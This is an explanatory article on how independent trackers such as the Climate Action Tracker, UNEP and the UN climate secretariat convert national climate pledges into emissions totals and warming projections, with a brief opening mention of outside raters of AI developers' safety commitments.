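# How independent trackers judge whether climate pledges meet the Paris temperature goal, and how outside raters of AI developers compare

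## The temperature goal, national pledges and the bodies that compare them

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the main international treaty on climate change. The countries that have joined it, called parties, share a temperature goal, but each writes its own climate pledge. No court, committee or UN office is responsible for ruling on whether a pledge is enough. Trackers do part of this work by converting pledges into tonnes of emissions, estimating the warming that would follow and comparing it with the goal. The three most important are the Climate Action Tracker, the Emissions Gap Report of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the synthesis reports of the UN climate secretariat. AI developers also write their own safety commitments, and the outside raters who score those commitments face many of the same problems.

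### The goal and the pledges

Article 2 of the *Paris Agreement*, adopted under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), sets the temperature goal. The parties aim to keep warming since pre-industrial times "well below 2 °C" while "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C. Article 2 leaves out several details needed to test a pledge against this goal. It gives no date and no probability with which warming should stay below either number. It also does not divide the remaining emissions among countries or specify whether warming may exceed 1.5 °C for some decades and then fall back.

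Two other provisions give limited guidance. Under Article 4, the parties aim for global emissions to peak as soon as possible and, in the second half of the century, to reach "net zero", a balance between what people emit and what forests and other sinks remove. Article 2 adds that countries will carry out the treaty in line with equity and their "common but differentiated responsibilities", a UN phrase meaning that every country is responsible for acting, but not all to the same degree. The treaty gives no formula for dividing that responsibility among countries.

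A party's pledge is called its nationally determined contribution, or NDC. Article 4 obliges each party to prepare one, to submit a new one every five years and to supply enough information for others to understand it. The secretariat keeps all NDCs in a public registry. Article 4 is less strict about what a pledge must contain. Each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The article says developed countries "should" lead with absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, and it encourages developing countries to move towards such cuts over time. A party must pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving its pledge, but it is not obliged to achieve it.

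Some of these expectations are demanding as written, but Article 4 does not appoint anyone to decide whether a pledge is the most a country could manage. If a government is the only judge of its own pledge, it will seldom conclude that it could have promised more.

### Why no official body rules on a pledge

Three later articles set up machinery for checking, and each stops short of the pledge itself.

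Article 13 requires each party to regularly submit an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its NDC. Technical experts review how far the party has carried out and achieved its pledge, check whether its information follows the common reporting rules and point out where it could improve. The party also discusses its progress with other governments. The experts may well notice that a country is missing its own target, but they take the target itself as given. A country with a weak pledge and excellent reporting could therefore come through the review better than one with an ambitious pledge and patchy data. Article 13 also requires the process to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty.

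Article 14 does address adequacy, but only for the world as a whole. The parties assess their collective progress towards the treaty's goals in a "global stocktake", held first in 2023 and then every five years. The outcome is meant to inform the next round of NDCs, which governments still update "in a nationally determined manner". The parties can therefore conclude that the world is falling far short of the goals without holding any one country responsible.

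The expert committee established under Article 15 of the Paris Agreement helps parties implement the treaty and promotes compliance. It must be transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive. Even a committee with stronger powers would have trouble acting on a weak pledge, because no provision assigns any country a quantity of emissions, so a low target is not on its face a breach.

The wording suggests that governments intended this, and they have kept to it since. According to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), in 2023 they "encouraged" one another to submit new NDCs in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C, in the light of different national circumstances. In the same decision, they reaffirmed that each country determines its own NDC.

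### The three trackers

The Climate Action Tracker (CAT) is the oldest and bluntest of the three. It began in 2009, six years before the treaty, and two research organisations, Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, now run it. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research was a partner until 2016 and the consultancy Ecofys until 2019. The CAT describes itself as an independent scientific project. It has no mandate from the treaty's parties, though the German government and several foundations have helped to fund it. It publishes a global update every year and assesses countries individually. Climate Action Tracker's *What is CAT?* gives its coverage as 34 countries and the EU, which together account for about 85% of global emissions and some 70% of the world's people; the country menu on the CAT website has since grown to 41 countries and the EU. In its *Warming Projections Global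 Update* (2026), the team accused the United States, Canada and New Zealand of rolling back climate action "at a staggering level".

UNEP has published its Emissions Gap Report every year since 2010, in recent years shortly before the annual UN climate conference. The seventeenth edition came out on 21 October 2026. UNEP is a UN body, but it has no role in reviewing pledges under the Paris Agreement, and its report has the status of a scientific study. UNEP's *The emissions gap report 2017* (2017) describes the report as "an up-to-date scientific assessment of the global progress" towards the cuts that the long-term goal requires. Many of the authors work at outside institutes. IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026) lists several from IIASA, an applied systems analysis institute in Austria, and others from the World Resources Institute and NewClimate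 Institute.

In the Emissions Gap Report, UNEP assesses the world and groups of countries, but does not grade individual countries as the CAT does. In 2025, for example, it found that the G20, the group of large economies, was collectively off track even for its 2030 pledges. The report does include some national figures. The 2025 edition estimated that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C of warming. After the formal comment period had closed, the US government asked UNEP to remove the data about the United States. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, called that "obviously impossible", according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

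These two trackers share some staff and data. NewClimate Institute (2025), one of the CAT's two parent organizations, has contributed to UNEP's report every year since 2014. In 2025 one of its staff sat on the report's steering committee and another co-led the chapter on pledges and G20 progress. According to the Climate Action Tracker, UNEP also drew on the CAT's 2025 update for its 2026 edition. Agreement between the two is therefore useful evidence, but weaker than agreement between unconnected trackers would be.

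The synthesis reports have the firmest mandate and the narrowest scope. The UNFCCC secretariat, which also serves the Paris Agreement, writes them at the request of the parties, who provided for a synthesis of the pledges in 2015 and asked for annual updates in 2021. The 2025 edition covers the 64 new NDCs that entered the registry between January 2024 and the end of September 2025, from countries with about 30% of global emissions in 2019. The secretariat presents combined results for those parties and does not grade individual countries. It also cautioned that this set of pledges was too limited to support broad conclusions about the world.

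UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) counted 60 parties with new targets for 2035, which accounted for 63% of global emissions. The UN climate secretariat's report has the same cut-off date and counted about as many countries, but they accounted for only half that share of emissions. The shares differ because UNEP also counted targets that governments had announced but not yet filed. The secretariat works for the parties and keeps to the documents they have submitted. Outside analysts are freer to include announcements, at the risk that some never become formal pledges.

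### The terms the trackers share

All three measure emissions in GtCO2e. One GtCO2e is the amount of greenhouse gases with a warming effect comparable to that of a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so analysts can add methane, nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases to CO2 in a single total. UNEP estimated the 2025 total at 58.4 GtCO2e, plus or minus 5.5. The figure comes from UNEP's executive summary, as reprinted by the news blog Desdemona Despair in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The estimate was about 0.1 GtCO2e lower than the 2024 total, but the margin of error was about fifty times as large as that difference, so UNEP declined to say whether emissions had risen or fallen.

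Land use, land-use change and forestry (LULUCF) makes total emissions especially hard to interpret. The sector emits carbon dioxide, as when people clear or burn forest, and absorbs it as trees grow. In 2025 its net CO2 emissions fell by about 0.5 GtCO2e, partly because 2024 had been an exceptional year for wildfires, while fossil-fuel emissions grew by between 0.4% and 1.1%, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. A quiet fire season can thus make total emissions appear to have stopped rising, so it helps to look at figures without LULUCF as well. On that basis, the G20's emissions, excluding the African Union, rose by 0.7%.

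Countries make unconditional pledges, which they promise to meet with their own means, and conditional pledges, which depend on outside support such as finance or technology. Many NDCs contain both, so adding up pledges usually gives a range. For the 64 NDCs in its 2025 synthesis, the UNFCCC secretariat estimated emissions of around 13.0 GtCO2e in 2035, or 12.3 GtCO2e if every conditional element were also implemented.

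Trackers also distinguish between what governments are doing and what they have pledged. A current-policies scenario projects emissions if governments carry out only the policies they already have. A pledge scenario assumes that they also meet their NDCs for 2030 and 2035. The most hopeful scenarios add net-zero targets, which are often decades away. The CAT has two scenarios of this kind. One includes only long-term targets that governments have submitted and made binding, while the "optimistic" scenario includes all the targets they have announced. In November 2026, the CAT projected 2.7°C of warming by 2100 on current policies and 1.9°C if governments kept every promise. Headlines that give a single figure for future warming are usually based on one of these scenarios but don't specify which.

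"Overshoot" is a period in which warming exceeds 1.5°C before it comes back down. UNEP measures warming as an average over several decades, so a single year above 1.5°C does not count. It used to compare pledges with pathways that had "no or limited" overshoot, meaning that warming temporarily exceeded the limit by less than 0.1°C, if at all. In October 2026 it concluded that emissions had stayed too high for too long for those pathways to remain within reach. In the lowest overshoot it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That return would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air over the century, and UNEP is unsure whether removal on that scale is possible.

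UNEP holds that a path like that still meets the temperature goal, because peak warming stays well below 2°C and the world keeps pursuing 1.5°C. "1.5 target is still the goal," Andersen said in PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says*, though warming now has to come back down to it. The treaty's wording allows this interpretation but doesn't require it, and the trackers had to choose an interpretation before they could measure pledges against the goal.

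Warming projections also come with a probability, because it is uncertain how strongly the climate will respond to a given amount of emissions. UNEP states its projections at a likelihood of more than 66%. If it projects warming of up to 2.5°C, there is still a chance of up to one in three that the same emissions would lead to more. Its lowest-overshoot scenario has a 66% chance of holding peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, but only about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Better odds of returning to 1.5°C would require deeper cuts, and the same pledges would then look worse. Analysts choose which odds to use, because the treaty doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

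### From pledge to verdict

A tracker's analysts first estimate how much each country would emit in the target year if it met its pledge, and add up the results. They extend that total to the end of the century and run it through a climate emulator, a fast, simplified climate model, to estimate the warming. The CAT uses an emulator called MAGICC. Then they pick a benchmark pathway, a modelled course of emissions that meets a stated temperature limit with a stated probability. The emissions gap is the expected emissions minus the emissions on that pathway.

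The gap is calculated for the world as a whole. Assessing a single country requires dividing the effort among countries, either by what each owes in fairness or by where cuts would cost least. The Climate Action Tracker (CAT) does both and uses the results to give a grade.

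## Adding up the pledges as tonnes of emissions

Governments choose both the form and the strength of their targets. Some promise a percentage cut from a past year's emissions, others a cut from forecast emissions or in emissions per unit of GDP, and some name only the year their emissions will peak. To get a global total, analysts have to convert all of these into tonnes for the same year. Most conversions need a forecast or an assumption that the government did not supply, so analysts who make different assumptions get different totals from the same pledges.

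### From wording to tonnes

UNFCCC's *Technical document*, the methods annex to the 2025 synthesis report, gives detailed rules for converting pledges into tonnes. If a government states how much it expects to emit in the target year, the secretariat uses that figure. If the pledge is a percentage cut from a base year, an analyst looks up that year's emissions and subtracts the percentage. The EU, for example, has promised to emit 66–73% less in 2035 than it did in 1990, according to the International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*. The base-year figure can change when a country corrects its inventory of past emissions. If the correction adds 5%, the same percentage target allows 5% more emissions. To stop such corrections from looking like changes in ambition, the secretariat recalculated most older pledges with the same updated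 data as the new ones.

Other governments measure the cut from "business as usual", a forecast of what they would emit without the promised effort. Suppose a country emits 1 GtCO2e today, forecasts 2 Gt for 2035 and promises to emit 30% less than that forecast. Its limit would be 1.4 Gt, 40% more than it emits now. The government often writes the forecast as well as the percentage, and exaggerating the forecast makes the pledge easier to keep without changing the percentage. Some NDCs have given the percentage without the forecast, so analysts have to supply one. Nigeria has now given up this kind of target. The IEA reports that it pledges to emit 32.2% less in 2035 than in 2018, which leaves much less to interpret.

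Intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of GDP, depend on a forecast of a different kind. Take a country that emits 10 GtCO2e a year and promises to emit 45% less per unit of GDP in ten years' time. If its economy stayed the same size, it could emit 5.5 Gt. The economy will probably grow, so the analyst multiplies by the growth expected over the decade:

allowed emissions = 10 × (1 − 0.45) × (1 + annual growth rate)^10

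If the economy grows 5% a year, it ends up 1.63 times as large, and the country may emit 8.96 Gt. At 4% a year, it ends up 1.48 times as large, and the country may emit 8.14 Gt. One percentage point of growth therefore changes the emissions allowed under the same pledge by 0.82 Gt. Above about 6.2% a year, the country could meet the pledge while emitting more than it does today.

Growth forecasts for ten years ahead are often wrong by more than a percentage point. The secretariat therefore multiplies the promised intensity by several official and third-party GDP projections and includes the resulting range in its total. If a finance ministry overestimates growth, using official projections alone would make the pledge look weaker in tonnes than it will probably turn out to be.

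A promise to peak emissions by a certain year sets a date but no level. China's 2035 target also leaves the level uncertain, because Beijing counts the cut from the peak. Insurance Journal's *UN Sees World’s Emissions Falling 10% by 2035* (2025) describes the target as a 7–10% cut in net greenhouse gas emissions. A 10% cut would leave 12.6 Gt if emissions peaked at 14 Gt, and 13.5 Gt if they peaked at 15 Gt. With the higher peak, a 7% cut would leave almost 14 Gt. Such a target also gives a government some reason to let emissions rise before the peak, because a higher peak allows higher emissions afterwards.

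Some pledges cannot be converted to tonnes. A government may list policies, such as planting trees or improving public transport, without estimating their effect on emissions, and the secretariat then leaves them out. Of the 64 parties with new NDCs in its October 2025 report, it could use 2035 targets from 57. Still, the secretariat found far fewer intensity targets and unquantified baselines among the new NDCs than among earlier ones, so the 2035 totals should involve less guesswork than the 2030 totals did.

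Even two targets stated in tonnes may not be directly comparable. To express methane or refrigerant gases as CO2, analysts multiply them by a factor for their warming effect over a century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has revised those factors several times, and governments use different versions. The secretariat and Climate Resource, a firm that publishes its own estimates of national pledges, both convert everything to the latest set. Climate Resource's *Methodology* (2023) gives a correction factor of 1.4 for hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants, relative to the IPCC's older values. Without this correction, a country that still uses the older values would appear to emit less than it does.

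### Emissions that no target covers

A target may apply to the whole economy or only to some gases and sectors. The UNFCCC found that 89% of the parties with new NDCs in October 2025 had economy-wide targets, up from 81% in their previous pledges. When a target is partial, analysts have to estimate the emissions it doesn't cover. Climate Resource assumes that these emissions will follow a current-policies scenario. Its analysts acknowledge that this may overestimate global emissions, but they prefer to err in that direction because polluting industries may move to countries and sectors without a target.

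Countries do not include international shipping and aviation in their national inventories, so trackers count them separately. In its 2025 method, the secretariat assumed that aviation emissions would stay at 85% of their 2019 level until 2035, in line with a goal of the International Civil Aviation Organization. It assumed that ships would emit 20–30% less in 2030 than in 2008, on the way to the International Maritime Organization's goal of net zero around 2050. The total therefore shows what would happen if both industries, like governments, met their goals. The CAT takes its figures from its own assessments of the two industries.

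The national figures still do not add up to the best scientific estimates of world emissions, because some inventories are old and others omit whole gases. The secretariat applies a scaling factor to its global series to 2030 so that the projection starts from the accepted historical level. Without this step, a mismatch in the data could look like a sudden fall or rise in emissions.

### Conditional pledges and target ranges

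Conditional pledges add a political uncertainty, because nobody knows how much of the requested support will arrive. The conditions Climate Resource lists include finance, technology, training, access to carbon markets and the capacity of forests to absorb carbon. High-income industrialised countries make only unconditional pledges, so the uncertainty mostly concerns poorer countries' pledges, and richer governments can reduce it by providing finance.

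The secretariat calculates one total for unconditional pledges and another that includes every conditional element. Its usual headline figure is the average of the two. For the 113 parties in its November 2025 update, UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) put 2035 emissions at 32.7 GtCO2e on unconditional pledges alone and 31.4 Gt with conditional ones included, for an average of 32.1 Gt. The average roughly assumes that half of the conditional cuts go ahead, which no government has promised.

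If a party makes only conditional promises, the secretariat assumes for the unconditional total that the party's emissions stay at the level of its previous target. The total could therefore understate emissions from a poor country that would let them rise without support.

Whether conditional commitments are counted can decide whether emissions appear to rise or fall. The IEA estimates that energy-related CO2 emissions would grow by 0.4% a year between 2024 and 2035 under the new NDCs. If countries also met their conditional commitments in full and on time, emissions would decline by 0.3% a year.

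Some governments also promise a range. For 2030, the United States promised a cut of 50–52% from 2005 and Canada one of 40–45%. Climate Resource calculates emissions for both ends, and for both readings when a pledge's wording permits a stronger and a weaker one. The possible totals therefore range from the weakest reading of the unconditional pledges to the strongest reading of the conditional ones.

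### Forests and other land

The secretariat's analysts single out land use, land-use change and forestry (LULUCF) as a major source of uncertainty. Some governments count each tonne that land emits or absorbs just like a tonne from a power station. Others follow special accounting rules, and some exclude wildfires and insect damage as natural disturbances. If a government intends to exclude fires from its target, the secretariat also subtracts them from the base year as far as the data allow, because a bad fire season in that year would otherwise make the target look easier than it is. For future years, the secretariat uses the government's own land projections if they exist, and if not, it may assume that the latest reported figure will stay constant.

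Countries also disagree about how much forest carbon to count. Forests absorb some carbon without any human effort, and a country can report part of that natural uptake in its inventory. Russia, according to Climate Resource, has proposed to count projected increases in the carbon stored in unmanaged forests. If analysts accepted this, it would account for most of the reduction in Russia's emissions and make the pledge look considerably more ambitious. Partly for this reason, Climate Resource leaves land use, land-use change and forestry (LULUCF) out of its main totals. It adds that large changes between editions of the land data often reflect a new method rather than a change in the forests.

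The secretariat's November 2025 figures show how much the choice matters. Without LULUCF, it projected global emissions of 49.4 GtCO2e in 2035, 7% less than in 2019. With LULUCF, it projected 48.9 Gt, 12% less than in 2019. The 2035 levels differ by only 0.5 Gt, but the cut is nearly twice as large with LULUCF because the 2019 starting point is higher. The percentages imply 2019 emissions of about 53 Gt without LULUCF and 55.6 Gt with it. Land was therefore a net source of about 2.5 Gt in 2019, and by 2035 it would absorb a net 0.5 Gt or so.

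That turnaround of roughly 3 Gt is nearly half of the 12% cut. It would require much less deforestation and a lot of regrowth, and drought or fire could undo part of it. The 7% figure depends more on power stations, vehicles and factories, where governments have better control and analysts have better data. It is probably the better guide to whether economies are changing, but a projection of warming has to include land as well because the climate responds to all emissions.

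### Countries without a usable pledge

Many parties had no target for 2035 when the secretariat made its November projection, so it estimated their emissions beyond their last targets in two ways. One method held emissions constant, and the other moved them towards the party's long-term target, such as net zero by 2060. The secretariat reports that the results were similar.

Long-term targets are open to interpretation. Climate Resource notes that India's goal of net zero by 2070 could mean all greenhouse gases or only CO2. If a target covers only CO2, the secretariat assumes the country's emissions of methane and other greenhouse gases will grow as they would under current policies. If the target year is after 2050, it estimates the 2050 level by drawing a straight line from the last near-term target to the long-term one. These decisions have little effect on totals for 2035 but matter much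 more when trackers extend their totals to 2100.

The Climate Action Tracker has a larger gap to fill because it studies only some countries in detail. These countries produced 81% of global emissions in 2010, not counting LULUCF, according to its *Global emissions and temperature*. For the remaining countries, the team can either take a figure from NDCmitiQ, a software tool that Annika Günther and colleagues built to turn pledges into emissions automatically, or assume business as usual, using a published baseline. The team says it lacks the resources to assess every NDC and that any cuts in these countries would be small compared with total emissions. It monitors them and would adjust its figures if one departed sharply from the baseline.

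If the unassessed countries produced 19% of world emissions and their pledges would cut that by a tenth, assuming business as usual for them would make the global total roughly 1 GtCO2e too high. That is under 2% of the total, so the team's judgement is reasonable. But it is more than many countries emit, and the error is all in one direction, because the method gives those countries no credit for pledges they might keep.

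The CAT also treats land separately. Its team starts from a business-as-usual pathway for global deforestation, divides it among countries and subtracts the reductions that individual governments have proposed.

According to the IEA, more than 130 countries had submitted new NDCs by 27 March 2026, covering close to 75% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions. Pledges were still missing from countries that produce about 85% of emissions in North Africa and 45% in the Middle East. Analysts have to make their own assumptions about these countries' future emissions. Assuming that emissions stay constant may be too optimistic, because several of these economies depend on oil and gas exports.

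### When a country is already on course to beat its target

Some targets are so weak that a country will meet them without doing anything new. Climate Resource uses the term "hot air" for the emissions such a target allows beyond what the country is likely to produce. A tracker that accepts these targets at face value includes the hot air in its total, even though it will probably never be emitted.

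If a country's 2030 or 2035 target allows more emissions than the Climate Action Tracker (CAT) projects under current policies, the CAT replaces the target with the projection. For example, suppose country A promises to emit no more than 12 Gt but is on course for 10, while country B promises 5 Gt and is on course for 7. The pledges add up to 17 Gt, the same as emissions under current policies, so they seem to make no difference. Under the CAT's rule, A counts as 10 and B as 5, and the total of 15 Gt reflects the 2 Gt that B would have to cut to meet its pledge.

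The rule suits a tracker that wants to estimate future warming, since A has no reason to raise its emissions just because its pledge allows it. But the total then depends on policy projections as well as pledges. Those projections may be wrong, and the rule counts A's emissions as lower than A has committed to. If A's government repealed its renewable energy policies next year, A could emit 12 Gt and still meet its pledge.

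The estimate of hot air also depends on the projection. Until October 2023, Climate Resource compared targets with a scenario in which governments had no climate policies, and few pledges were weaker than that. It then switched to a scenario that includes existing policies. Many more countries' pledges were then found to contain hot air, although the pledges themselves had not changed. Climate Resource publishes its data both with and without hot air, so users can see how much difference it makes.

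The UN secretariat instead assumes that each party will emit exactly what its NDC implies, without judging whether it will fall short or do better. This rule is safer for a UN office that serves these governments, because it never has to tell one of them that its target is meaningless. As a result, the secretariat's total includes some hot air and will be higher than the CAT's, other things being equal.

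### One total from several modelling groups

UNEP collects estimates from several groups for its Emissions Gap Report. Over the years these have included the CAT, Climate Resource and PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency. UNEP uses the median, or middle, estimate and gives a range around it. If four groups estimated 50, 51, 53 and 58 Gt, the median would be 52, halfway between the middle two. The average would be 53, because the highest estimate pulls it up. A single group that treats forests or hot air unusually therefore has little influence on UNEP's central figure, though it widens the range.

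A median works best when the groups' errors are independent, but these groups' errors are only partly independent because they share some sources. Climate Resource bases its historical emissions on a database called PRIMAP-hist, which it now runs. The UN secretariat fills gaps in national data from the same database, and the CAT takes its business-as-usual pathways from a related PRIMAP product. Climate Resource and the secretariat also estimate uncovered emissions with versions of the same current-policies scenario, which a network of central banks commissioned to study financial risk. If PRIMAP overstated a large country's emissions, several estimates would be too high, and a median would not reveal the error. The spread between groups is a fair guide to how much the interpretation of pledges matters, but it probably understates the uncertainty in the underlying data.

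### What the UN secretariat publishes and what it leaves out

The secretariat uses the NDCs in the public registry, the long-term strategies that parties have filed, and their official inventories and progress reports, filling gaps from scientific databases. It also assumes that parties will not count the same cut twice. Under Article 6 of the treaty, one country can pay for a reduction in another and count it towards its own target. Of the parties covered in the UNFCCC's October 2025 report, 72% referred to using such transfers. If the buyer and the seller both counted the same reduction, actual emissions would be higher than the sum of the pledges.

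The secretariat has to estimate each party's emissions to produce that sum. It could use those estimates to rank the parties, but it publishes only combined results for groups of them. It compares the group's emissions, including emissions per person, only with IPCC scenarios. The report shows that 113 parties would together emit 12% less in 2035 than in 2019, but not which of them account for the cut and which are holding it back. This makes the report easy for governments to accept but nearly useless for judging any one of them.

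The editions differ in scope and method. For the first, in 2015, the secretariat added up the pledges that governments had submitted before the Paris conference. According to the UNFCCC's *Technical Annex*, it worked country by country and gas by gas and reported medians with a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. The 2025 editions instead report averages with a minimum and a maximum. That range is wider even for the same set of estimates, so a reader who compared the editions might wrongly conclude that the uncertainty had grown.

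The secretariat's later reports had nearly complete coverage. UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) and *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2024) each covered 168 NDCs from 195 parties, using each party's latest available NDC, however old it was. PreventionWeb's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* summarizes an edition with those numbers. It reports coverage of 95% of 2019 emissions and projected emissions of 53.0 GtCO2e in 2025 and 51.5 GtCO2e in 2030.

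A total that covers nearly the whole world can go into a climate model. According to Insurance Journal, the secretariat projected in 2024 that the world would be 2.1 to 2.8°C warmer in 2100 than in pre-industrial times.

### The two reports of autumn 2025

The 2025 report was meant to cover the new round of NDCs, which set targets for 2035, but most governments submitted them late. The 64 parties that filed by the end of September accounted for about 30% of global emissions, compared with 95% a year before. The share fell because the older pledges did not include targets for 2035, not because governments had withdrawn them.

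The secretariat had faced a similar shortage in early 2021, when it counted only the parties that had renewed their pledges by then and estimated their combined emissions in 2030 at 13.67 Gt (UNFCCC, 2021). In October 2025 it again counted only the parties with new pledges. It projected that their emissions would peak before 2030 and be 17% lower in 2035 than in 2019, with a range of 11–24%. The 2035 level was roughly on a straight line from their 2030 targets to their net-zero targets, and 6% below the 2030 level in their previous NDCs. Because the sample was so small, the secretariat did not estimate warming.

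The 17% figure also came from an unusual sample. China, the EU and India had not yet filed their pledges. The sample still included the very large US pledge submitted by the Biden administration, although the Trump administration was already leaving the treaty and no longer intended to keep it.

To give negotiators a more useful figure, the secretariat made a separate calculation that included targets governments had announced but not submitted. The website of the COP30 (2025) climate conference reports the result as a fall in global emissions of around 10% by 2035. Insurance Journal reported that the calculation covered about 80% of emissions and gave the base year as 1990, whereas the UN's other figures use 2019. The world emitted roughly a third less in 1990 than in 2019, so a 10% cut from the 1990 level would be much deeper than a 10% cut from the 2019 level.

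Within two weeks, 49 more parties had submitted new NDCs, including China and the EU with its member states. On 10 November the secretariat published an update that covered 113 parties and 69% of emissions. This time it projected a global total of 48.9 GtCO2e in 2035 with land use included, 12% below 2019. The range was 45.8 to 52.0 Gt, or 18% to 7% below 2019. The secretariat did not publish a temperature estimate with this update either.

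By then the secretariat had given four different figures for the cut in emissions by 2035: 17% for the first 64 parties, 10% for the world with announced targets, 12% for the world with submitted ones and 7% for the world without land use. The 12% appears twice in the update, because the 113 parties' own emissions, without land use, also fall by 12%. All of these figures are valid, but they cover different parties, targets or emissions.

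The update also includes a more flattering comparison. The secretariat wrote that, before the Paris Agreement, projections had shown emissions rising by 20–48% by 2035. It took that range from three IPCC-assessed scenarios with little or no climate policy, which were at the high end of what researchers expected. Much of the improvement in the outlook since then may owe more to cheap solar panels and batteries than to the treaty, so the comparison can't show how much of it the pledges caused.

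### The 2026 edition

The secretariat published a further edition on 27 October 2026. According to UNFCCC, it covers 127 new NDCs from 154 parties, recorded between January 2024 and the end of August 2026. The number of parties with new NDCs had reached 167 by 18 November, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a document from the COP31 negotiations in Türkiye.

The main result was worse than a year earlier. The pledges would cut global emissions by 6% by 2035, or 9% if countries also meet their conditional targets, according to *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News. The same report cites UNEP's figure of 2.6°C of warming this century.

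The departure of the United States explains part of the change, because the total no longer includes its pledge but still includes its emissions. It also explains why coverage barely grew, although 41 more parties had submitted NDCs since the November update. At the end of 2025, UNDP, the UN's development agency, counted 128 parties with about 78% of global emissions. Eight months later, the secretariat counted 154 parties with only 71%. The two bodies may measure shares slightly differently, but a large emitter had plainly dropped out of the count.

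A second cause was that the secretariat had to model the missing NDCs in October 2025, and actual pledges later replaced some of its assumptions. If a government submitted a weaker target than the secretariat had assumed, the projected total rose, even though the country had just made a pledge where it had none before.

How far the outlook worsened depends on which earlier figure is compared with the 6%. AFP used the 10% from October 2025. The November figure was 12%, but the drop from 12% to 6% is poor evidence that governments have halved their ambition, because the two figures may not cover the same things. The 12% includes land use, and AFP does not specify whether the 6% does. If the 6% excludes land use, it should be compared with the November figure of 7%, which is only one percentage point higher. The November figures also averaged conditional and unconditional pledges, while the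 6% may count only unconditional ones.

PBL's *The new NDCs for 2035*, an outside estimate published in June 2026, put the cut at 8–9% with unconditional pledges and 11–12% with conditional ones. These figures are two to three percentage points higher than the secretariat's from the same year. PBL used the 2035 targets that 104 parties had submitted by the end of March. Conditional pledges add about three points in both estimates, so the difference probably comes from how each treats countries without a target, land and the starting level of emissions.

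## From emissions in 2035 to warming in 2100

The current NDCs set no targets beyond 2035, but the warming estimates in the headlines are usually for 2100. Most of the emissions that determine those estimates fall in the 65 years between, so trackers have to assume how emissions will continue after 2035. Net-zero targets can inform that assumption where governments have them, but a tracker that wants to show what the near-term pledges alone would achieve has to leave them out.

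### Why the later years matter most

Much of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air for centuries. Warming therefore depends on the total emitted over time, and the relationship is close to a straight line. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 GtCO2 warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C:

CO2-driven warming ≈ 0.45°C × (total CO2 emitted, in Gt) ÷ 1,000

According to UNEP's 2026 summary, as reprinted by Desdemona Despair, five more years of emissions at current levels would add around 200 GtCO2 and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. The rule gives 0.09°C for the same emissions. The match is not independent evidence for the rule, because the climate models UNEP relies on reproduce much the same relationship. The rule also works in reverse. According to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, undoing 0.1°C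 of overshoot would mean permanently removing and storing about five years' worth of today's CO2 emissions.

By this rule, warming in 2100 depends mostly on emissions after 2035, which the pledges don't cover. Suppose two sets of pledges start from the same emissions in 2025 and differ by 5 GtCO2 in 2035. If the difference grows steadily over the ten years, the weaker set adds 25 Gt by 2035, which causes about 0.01°C of warming. If the difference then stays at 5 Gt until 2100, it adds another 325 Gt and about 0.15°C, more than nine-tenths of the extra warming.

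The rule applies only to CO2. Methane breaks down after about a decade, so the warming it causes depends more on the rate of emissions at the time than on the total since 1850. Trackers therefore use a climate model for the last step, but they still need an emissions path to put into it.

### The Climate Action Tracker's method

The CAT extends its emissions projections by assuming that governments will keep trying about as hard as their current pledges or policies require. This assumption is a guess about politics, and it leaves open how to measure effort in, say, 2070. Since 2015 the CAT has used a method called constant quantile extension. Gütschow, Jeffery and colleagues developed the method and published the first peer-reviewed description of it in *Extending Near-Term Emissions Scenarios to Assess Warming Implications of Paris Agreement NDCs* (2018).

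The analysts first add up countries' emissions in five regions: Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, the mostly rich members of the OECD, and Russia with other former Soviet states. They then compare each region with a large collection of scenarios from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. Research groups produced these scenarios with integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and land together. The Climate Action Tracker uses eight models that cover all sectors and gases. It leaves out scenarios with incomplete data or no regional figures. It also excludes those in which climate policy changes course, because they would contradict the assumption of steady effort.

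A quantile is a position in a ranking. Suppose 100 scenarios remain for Asia and the region's pledges add up to 24 Gt in 2035. If 40 of the scenarios have lower emissions in that year, the pledges are at the 40% quantile. For 2036, the analysts find the emissions level with 40 scenarios below it, and they do the same for every year to 2100. If that level is 15 Gt in 2060 and 6 Gt in 2100, those become Asia's projected emissions for those years. The 40 scenarios below that level can differ from year to year, so the extended path may not match any scenario that a model produced.

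If Asian governments strengthened their pledges to 22 Gt, the region would move to the 30% quantile. The path at that quantile might fall to 10 Gt by 2060, so a difference of 2 Gt in 2035 would have grown to 5 Gt. The CAT's team intends this effect because a country that builds more wind farms and power lines by 2035 will also find it easier to cut emissions afterwards. In practice, the team fits a straight line through a region's quantiles in the last years with country data and holds the resulting quantile constant. The published method starts the extension in 2030 or 2050, depending on how far ahead the scenario's targets reach.

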